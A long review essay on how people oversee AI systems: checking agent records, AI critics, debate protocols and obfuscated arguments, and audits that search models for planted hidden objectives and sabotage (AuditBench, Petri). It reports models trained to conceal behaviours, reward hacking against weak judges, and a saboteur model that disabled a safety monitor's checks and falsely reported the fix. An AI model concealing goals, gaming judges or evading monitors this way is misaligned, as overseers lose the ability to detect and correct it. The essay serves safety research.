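The scores from 2022 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. The CriticGPT tests used short pieces of code and didn't cover bugs spread across many parts of a program. More recent AI reviewers, such as AISLE's scanner and Mythos Preview, search whole software projects, but much as before, a model reports possible faults and people confirm them.

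### Errors in an agent's record

People also increasingly have to check work that an AI agent did over many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its actions with text and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

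One task in the first study was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Many participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

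The second study tried three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because the plan may be sensible even if the agent carried out one step badly.

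For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages.

| Result | Ordinary record | New interface |
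|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface made people faster, but they didn't catch more errors. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Such a small study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in detection, and its estimates of time and confidence are also rough.

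The annotations probably contributed to the false confidence because they followed the agent's own account. The researchers wrote them by hand, but if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface displayed a green tick. Participants also tended to check things with a clear right or wrong answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they were trusting the agent to have searched thoroughly, "but I can't really check that".

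### Where the critique is silent

A reader given a list of possible faults may check those and stop looking for others. Suppose a piece of work has ten faults, of which a person working alone would find four and a model lists six. If the person confirms the model's six and searches for the rest as carefully as they would alone, they should find about 7.6 faults in total on average. If they only check the list, they find six.

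Catching six faults is still better than catching four, so an experiment that counted only the total would show that the model had helped. But the chance of catching a fault the model missed would have fallen from 40% to zero. This matters most if the AI under review can predict what the reviewing model will miss, because it could put a fault there that the overseer would have been more likely to catch without help.

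None of these experiments measured this effect directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. People reviewing code seldom added their own comments to CriticGPT's, which could mean that they stopped looking or that they had little to add. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people with a model's help found slightly more valid flaws beyond the planted ones, 0.24 per summary compared with 0.18 without help. That is mildly reassuring, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and some of those flaws may have come from the model's list.

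To test directly whether a criticism narrows reviewers' search, researchers could plant two faults in each piece of work, show some reviewers a criticism that mentions only one, and check whether they find the other less often than reviewers who saw no criticism. The test should include experts as well as beginners, since experts can find more of the faults that a criticism leaves out.

Reading the work before seeing the criticisms might reduce the problem. Bowman and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. One of their participants found that asking the model for facts before asking for its answer helped avoid "false answers the assistant could have provided". But a first reading takes time, which the overseer was trying to save, and it may not help much if the person doesn't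 know the subject.

An overseer could also measure the effect during ordinary work. The review software could occasionally withhold one of the model's criticisms, chosen at random, and record whether the person found the fault anyway before showing the criticism. If people almost never found the withheld faults, the overseer would know they were only checking the model's list. If they often found them, that would be weaker evidence that they could find what the model misses, because the model was able to find every withheld fault.

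## Debate when neither side can point to the flaw

A model that criticises an answer may list only the faults that are easy to find. In a debate, a model wins by showing the judge a fault that its opponent can't explain away, so it has a reason to look for the fault that matters most.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In a zero-sum game, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. After training, developers can use a model's answers without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The judge relies on the opponent to know where an answer is wrong and to point out the error so that the judge can check it.

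### One claim, split until someone can check it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model submits a large code change, and its opponent says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right. The opponent disputes one line, which calls a software library, and says the library doesn't behave that way. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

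A debate can be this short because it follows a single line of argument. A debater who abandons that line for another one loses.

Suppose a debater claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, when there are actually 78,498. The debater has to say how many of them are below 500,000. If the debater gives the correct figure for the lower half, the extra prime must be in the upper half, so the opponent points there. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about whether one number is prime, which the judge can test.

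Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can handle problems whose solutions are quick to verify, like a completed sudoku, by checking one model's answers. If it judges debates instead, it can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

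The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge decides the final point correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The assumption about computing power turned out to matter a great deal, because at every split the opponent has to know which half contains the mistake. A real model may know that the total is wrong without knowing which half is wrong.

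### A hundred steps and one mistake

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. It found that someone defending a wrong answer could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate.

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps being true, and exactly one is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from solving the problem another way, but can only guess which step to challenge. In 99% of such debates, the judge checks a true step and the wrong answer wins.

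The judge learns very little from checking one step of a 100-step argument. If the argument seemed as likely to contain one false step as to be sound, finding that the checked step is true lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49.7%. The opponent can say that one of the steps must be wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. To have a 95% chance of checking the false step, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps, and the debate would save almost no work.

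Judges also make mistakes. If the judge gets 2% of steps wrong, a debater with a sound argument loses 2% of debates and one with the flawed argument loses about 3%. Training on these results would do little to discourage the flawed argument, especially if it is easier to write.

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to build an argument with a flaw neither debater can locate. To defend a false claim, a debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies the claim. If A is false, the first part is false. If A is true, the second part is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one part is false, but a debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

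The debater can then defend both parts in the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds the argument has 128 statements, one of which is false, so a statement picked at random is 99.2% likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano say they could build arguments whose flaws neither side could point to for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two of them had around 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out, and the two sides' estimates at the points where the arguments stopped differed by at most about four percentage points. But the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the problem may be less common than their experience suggests.

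### Why cross-examination didn't help

Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to stop several other tricks. One was to use a vague word early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, which they addressed with cross-examination. Whenever a model makes a statement, the software saves a copy of the model, and the opponent can question this copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answers to protect that part. In the human version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

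Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story. A debater with an obfuscated argument can define every term clearly and answer every question consistently without changing theirs. They don't know where the false step is, so questioning can't get them to reveal it.

In theory, cross-examination lets a judge settle even harder problems than those in PSPACE, but this result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can essentially trust only what the honest debater has the resources to verify.

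An honest debater who can't point to the flaw could attack the argument as a whole. Suppose someone claims that a 617-digit number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing any factors. The debater could explain that factors of such numbers are extremely hard to find, so failing to point to one is little evidence that the number is prime.

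Barnes and Christiano think this reply would probably work for prime numbers. In physics, though, the honest debater may distrust an argument because of experience with many similar problems, much as experienced auditors recognise patterns of error. That kind of knowledge is hard to pass to a judge during a debate.

### Putting a probability on every step

One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so that the outcome doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in 2024 that a version of this works. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a calculation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in steps a person could judge.

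Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to avoid this. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into sub-claims. The estimator doesn't have to find the false one, and only says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one the judge can decide. In the last round, the prover's reward is:

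*reward = direction × (truth − estimate)*

The direction is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if the prover called it too high. The truth is 1 for a true sub-claim and 0 for a false one.

In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a step and says 99% is too low, the prover gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Over many debates, these average out to zero (0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99), so the prover can't benefit from a flaw that neither side can locate.

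The estimator also has to specify how the probabilities of the steps are related. If the steps were independent, 99% for each would give a 37% chance that all 100 were true. But the estimator can claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which makes each step 99% likely and the conclusion certainly wrong. In the earlier rounds, the prover can also earn rewards by showing that one round's estimates are inconsistent with the next round's, but these estimates are consistent, so the prover can't earn those rewards here.

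The difficulty is that a dishonest estimator can give the same answer when all 100 steps are true. Its estimate for the conclusion is then completely wrong, but the prover can show an error of only 0.01 in any one step. To make up for this, the protocol increases the stakes each round by a factor called ρ (rho). For that to work, the argument has to be stable:

*chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one sub-claim changes*

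Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. The claim is false only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong. An estimator who denies the claim therefore has to give the 66 studies an average chance of at least 26% of being wrong, and the prover can win by picking one that is sound. ρ is about 4 for this argument, compared with 100 for an argument in which all 100 steps have to hold.

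### What the proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can always earn a minimum average reward if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim. They also proved that for any strategy a dishonest prover might use, including unstable or obfuscated arguments, some estimator could keep the average reward for wrong answers close to zero. Because the first guarantee requires a stable argument, the protocol rejects some sound arguments that depend on every detail.

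How much this limits debate depends on how many important arguments are stable, which nobody seems to have measured. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where people weigh many pieces of evidence, as in much of science and law, and suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematics. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either short or robust enough to check.

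The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The upper bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims in a round, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover would have to split the 100-step argument into only a few pieces at a time.

A more serious gap is that the proof shows a good estimator exists but not how to train one. The procedure in the proof needs the correct answers, which the overseer lacks. The guarantee also covers the average over many questions, not each one, and it assumes the human judge's decisions are correct. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The July 2026 version uses a corrected definition of stability.

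### Picking a step at random

In October, four of the same researchers proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). If the opponent objects that an argument depends too much on a few sub-claims, the debater who made the argument loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that affect the conclusion more, and the debate continues from there. The opponent has to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which parts are true.

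If the conclusion is false, each random choice has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. With *d* rounds, the chance of exposing the error is therefore at least 1/ρ^*d*. The overseer can raise this chance by repeating the debate. The table assumes three rounds, with every sub-claim resting on the same kind of argument.

| What the conclusion rests on | Sub-claims that must be false if it is wrong | Chance of picking a false one | Chance after three rounds | Debates for a 95% chance of exposing the error |
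|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies, with 66 said to support it | 17 of 66 | 26% | 1.7% | About 170 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 said to support it | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.0008% | About 370,000 |
| All of 100 steps | 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

In the first row, 170 debates replace checking nearly a million final claims. In the last row, checking all million claims would take less work than holding the debates.

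Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it only asks the judge questions and uses no knowledge of how the judge decides. A better protocol alone therefore won't solve the problem of arguments that a single hidden error can overturn.

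For example, the claim that none of 10,000 code changes exposes the passwords is as fragile as the 100-step argument. Redundancy can make such a claim more robust. If outsiders can only get in when three separate barriers all fail, a false claim of safety means all three are faulty, so checking any one of them would expose the error.

If the judge recognises a false claim only 40% of the time, the 26% in the first row falls to about 10%. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can also frame true evidence so that the judge verifies the right claim and still draws the conclusion the debater wants.

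### Did the debaters know where to look?

In many early experiments, the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't. Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal single pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels from the debate, the classifier named the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the same advantage in later work on questions about stories. In experiments led by Michael in 2023 and Khan in 2024, the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge, and debate could then beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. The benefit shrank when the judge could read the story too, so part of it probably came from showing the judge the right passage. A 2024 study led by Kenton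 found smaller gains on tasks that included maths and coding. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training could help, although an earlier attempt had shown no significant benefit.

Elasky and colleagues removed the advantage by letting the judge see everything. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

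In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate had no effect on the judge's accuracy. But the judges did less checking themselves. When one judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the theory, since an opponent who can't tell that something is wrong can't alert the judge to it.

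*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method, its original purpose. A Google model was trained on maths problems, with rewards from a weaker judge model. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Rewards based on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

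The judge in this experiment ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could win by solving the problem and getting a different result, without finding the step that went wrong. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured its long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues also cite work by Wells and others in which a trained critic misled the judge with baseless criticisms, although the solver's accuracy still improved.

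The effect of debate also varies by judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, all on scientific and technological discoveries. Its title is too sweeping about AI judges, because in one comparison debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. In the same comparison, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%, though that change could be due to chance.

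Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. Neither role learned reliably, with the estimator's accuracy staying around 60% and the prover's behaviour hardly changing. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, but they used small models that often wrote sub-claims unrelated to the original claim. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they don't think their results refute the theory.

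Most debate experiments score only the judge's verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that few studies check whether a judge who rejects a flawed answer has found the real flaw. Its datasets mark where the errors are and include arguments that correctly call a program faulty but give the wrong reason. A judge persuaded by such an argument would get the verdict right, but a programmer who relied on it would fix the wrong part of the code.

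Testing obfuscation directly would require arguments with a false step that the researchers know but neither debater can find. Researchers could build these arguments around facts only they have, such as unpublished measurements, then measure how often the wrong answer wins and whether an estimator does better than an opponent who has to guess.

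## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Researchers have also hidden known faults in a model's behaviour to see whether others can find them. This search is harder to plan than an audit of a company's invoices, because nobody can list every conversation a model might have, and a fault may appear in only a few of them.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the objective was to get high scores from reward models, which developers use in training to predict how people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues taught Claude about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They then trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

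The teams didn't know what the objective was. Three of them had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed despite a lot of effort.

The training data may have helped a lot, because it included documents describing the invented flaws. A team that noticed chocolate in a fish soup could have searched the data for "chocolate" and found an explanation. An overseer of an ordinary model can't count on such a document existing. Only one team was limited to messages, so its failure could also be bad luck, but later work had a similar result. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and found that simple methods using only its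 text output didn't reveal the objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes having AI agents play instead, since they can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data search and tools for examining the model's internals won 13% of the time, and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

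Another agent received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The models and tasks differed, so the gap between 88% and 13% isn't a clean measure of how much a hint helps, but a description of the fault is about as strong a hint as an investigator can get.

### Fifty-six models, fourteen behaviours

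Testing investigators on one hidden objective gives little evidence of how well they search. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, one per model. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. One model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another uncritically praises users who work at Anthropic.

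Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods of training the models not to admit it, which made 56 models in all. Before this concealment training, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in about 51% of responses to probing prompts, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger concealment method cut these rates to roughly 2% and 1%.

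The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions were to identify the planted behaviour, which revealed that there was one. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

Several of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. The investigator can write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. Training a model not to confess mostly covers its ordinary answers, so it may be more likely to confess when prompted in these other ways.

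| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of these three techniques, with the investigator writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Answer openings, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Simulated user messages, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Text continuation, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
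| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The techniques helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The investigator could give that model a hint but didn't have to, so an overseer could use this method without already suspecting a particular behaviour.

Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. Text continuation with varied prompts succeeded on about 85% of runs with those models, and the overall rate of 58% implies only about 31% for models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined conversation training with the stronger concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of models Sheshadri and colleagues chose, and they don't know which group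 best resembles future AI systems.

### When the model supplies the hint

A tool helped the investigator find the behaviour involving Anthropic staff. In ordinary chats, the investigator had no particular reason to claim to work at Anthropic, and it rarely found the behaviour. The tool had the model write messages as if it were the user, and some of these invented users said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and saw the favouritism. With this tool and varied prompts, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

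Learning the topic of a hidden behaviour can be enough to find it. Another planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On one model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A tool that lists concepts active inside the model pointed to AI governance, and the investigator then asked about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. Varied prompts for answer openings or text continuation led to success in 15 runs.

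Like Mythos Preview's file ratings, these clues give the investigator something specific to check, but they may be stronger here than in ordinary models. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model briefly on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model. A fault that developed gradually over months of varied training might not leave such an obvious trace.

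### Who writes the scenarios

In Petri, an auditor model turns written instructions describing a scenario into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and inventing any files or tools the scenario needs. A third model scores the conversation for worrying behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so gaps in its scenarios can affect models the public uses.

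AuditBench ran Petri's 106 default scenarios three times on each model and gave the investigator the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The investigator's overall success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than the 35.5% it achieved with chat alone. The effect varied widely between behaviours. With Petri, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. For a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

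Deference often takes several turns to appear, and Petri's conversations can run to 15 turns. But the default scenarios mostly give the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. A conversation about a secret plan to disable a company's servers is unlikely to include an everyday question from a user, such as one about mousetraps. The scoring narrows the search further, because the investigator sees only the conversations that another model rated most alarming.

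The people who write the scenarios decide much of what the search can find, just as an auditor's risk assessment determines which accounts get checked. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, bringing the total to 181, including collusion between AI systems and conflicts between professional duty and ethics. The writers are encouraged to brainstorm widely, using real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then drop ideas that seem unlikely to produce informative results, and sometimes try drafts on older models that misbehave more readily. This is sensible, but it probably favours scenarios that expose faults some existing model already has.

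The 181 scenarios also aren't a random sample of the situations a model will be used in, so an overseer can't calculate a confidence level when the search finds no problems. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

An overseer could draw a random sample of real conversations instead. The sample would need about 30,000 conversations to give 95% confidence of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000. A well-chosen scenario might bring out the same behaviour on the first try. The sample would also cover only past uses of the model, so it couldn't rule out a fault that appears when somebody gives the model a new kind of job.

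### The same scenario, played differently

Even with a fixed list of scenarios, much depends on how the auditor model carries them out. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared ordinary Petri audits with more realistic ones that started from the same instructions. In the ordinary audits, the auditor typically made a blunt request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, and the auditor kept rephrasing it without success. The realistic audits placed the harmful part inside routine work for a plausible employer, or built up to it gradually. Sonnet 4.6 went along with a harmful request to a worrying degree in 4 conversations in the ordinary audits and 19 in the realistic ones.

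Stronger auditors are also sensitive to their instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 to run Petri audits of coding agents, with 20 conversations for nearly every combination of auditor, target and instructions. They looked for cheating on impossible coding tasks, among other behaviours. Giving the auditor records of the target's earlier attempts at such tasks raised the cheating score in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

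Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase by supplying only the abstract of the paper that introduced the tasks, so the auditor's study of the target's habits may not explain most of it. The abstract probably gave the auditor a better idea of what kind of situation invites cheating. Supplying an unrelated codebase as inspiration lowered the score in two pairings, in one of them from 4.8 to 1.3. The records also produced no increase when the behaviour was described differently. An overseer who ran only one of these versions could have concluded that the target cheats often or that it hardly ever does, depending on which one.

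Newer versions of Petri make it easier to vary such choices. Version 3.0 lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately, and an add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. Petri also connects to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth, which suits an overseer who already suspects a particular problem. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Independent development should make the results more credible, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios.

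### Good evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found useful evidence when they examined the output of some AuditBench tools directly, but those same tools did little to help the investigator. The researchers give three explanations.

The investigator often didn't use the tools, or used them badly. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the opening of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The second model helped so much because it wrote the varied prompts without relying on the investigator to come up with them.

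Tools also distracted the investigator. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of those runs it spent its questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Adjusting models for honesty made them confess to misconduct they had never been trained to commit, and the investigator followed these false leads. Luippold's auditors had a similar problem when managers steered them towards accounts without errors, although nobody was trying to mislead the investigator.

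Finally, the investigator could see the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion, which financial auditors would class as non-sampling risk. One model became increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. In another case, the planted behaviour was to write code that merely returns the expected test answers when a problem is impossible. The tool for reading internal concepts pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues write that "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard", whereas checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy.

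A more capable investigator might do better on all three counts, and the researchers expect the gap may narrow. Published follow-ups have mainly improved the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved honesty adjustment that found 83–91% of behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 42–44% for chat alone and 35–39% for the original adjustment. The original evidently scored poorly because of how it worked, not because of the basic idea. The new results don't cover models trained on conversations, which were harder for nearly every tool.

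Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The investigator's success rate on AuditBench was 59% with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool they tested. When they used it on the rebuilt version of the model from the 2025 game, the model described 16 of its 52 trained habits, up from 2 without the add-on, but never the objective behind them. An overseer who corrected those 16 habits would leave the other 36 and the objective in place.

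### What a correct guess is worth

Allowing ten guesses per run is generous, because at a 35.5% success rate an overseer receives about 28 guesses for every run that identifies the behaviour, and at 58% about 17. That may be acceptable if the guesses are easy to check, since an agent like Anthropic's test-builder could test for the specific behaviour each one describes. But every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would raise a convincing false alarm about a sound model.

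The 896 runs per set of tools measure performance on these 56 models quite precisely, but they cover only 14 kinds of behaviour, all of which the designers thought of. The researchers developed the tools on models with six of the 14. If future faults are of other kinds, the relevant sample size is closer to 14 than to 896.

An investigator may fail to find a hidden behaviour because the model seldom shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against a control, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from larger Llama models, whose behaviours may be stronger.

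### A rehearsal of a real audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a procedure much closer to what Anthropic does before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model, based on roughly 700 scenarios. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

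The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid it. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 2, the overall average is only about 2.08. The harmless models were also somewhat erratic, which made such a small difference impossible to see. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

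This is encouraging evidence for pairing a broad automated search with a person who reads the worst cases. But the researcher knew to look for sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the sabotaging models to hide it. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one model made the monitor's checks return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. A model that made its code slightly worse each time might not produce any conversation alarming enough to reach the top of the list.

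### Faults that nobody planted

AuditBench also contained an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for any behaviour other than the planted one, and found that some models went on to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts. The cause was a mistake in the training data, which they corrected before retraining the affected models and repeating the experiments.

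This open search found a natural fault, but the fault was very visible. The same scan flagged other oddities that the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce, and they can't rule out subtler problems.

An overseer could roughly estimate how many natural faults a search has missed by having two groups independently write scenarios and search the same model. Suppose one group confirms 20 faults and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second group found half of the first group's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 30, and the two groups, which found 25 between them, missed about five. The estimate would be too low if both groups tend to find the same easy faults, which is likely if they use the same AI investigator or start from the same list of scenarios.
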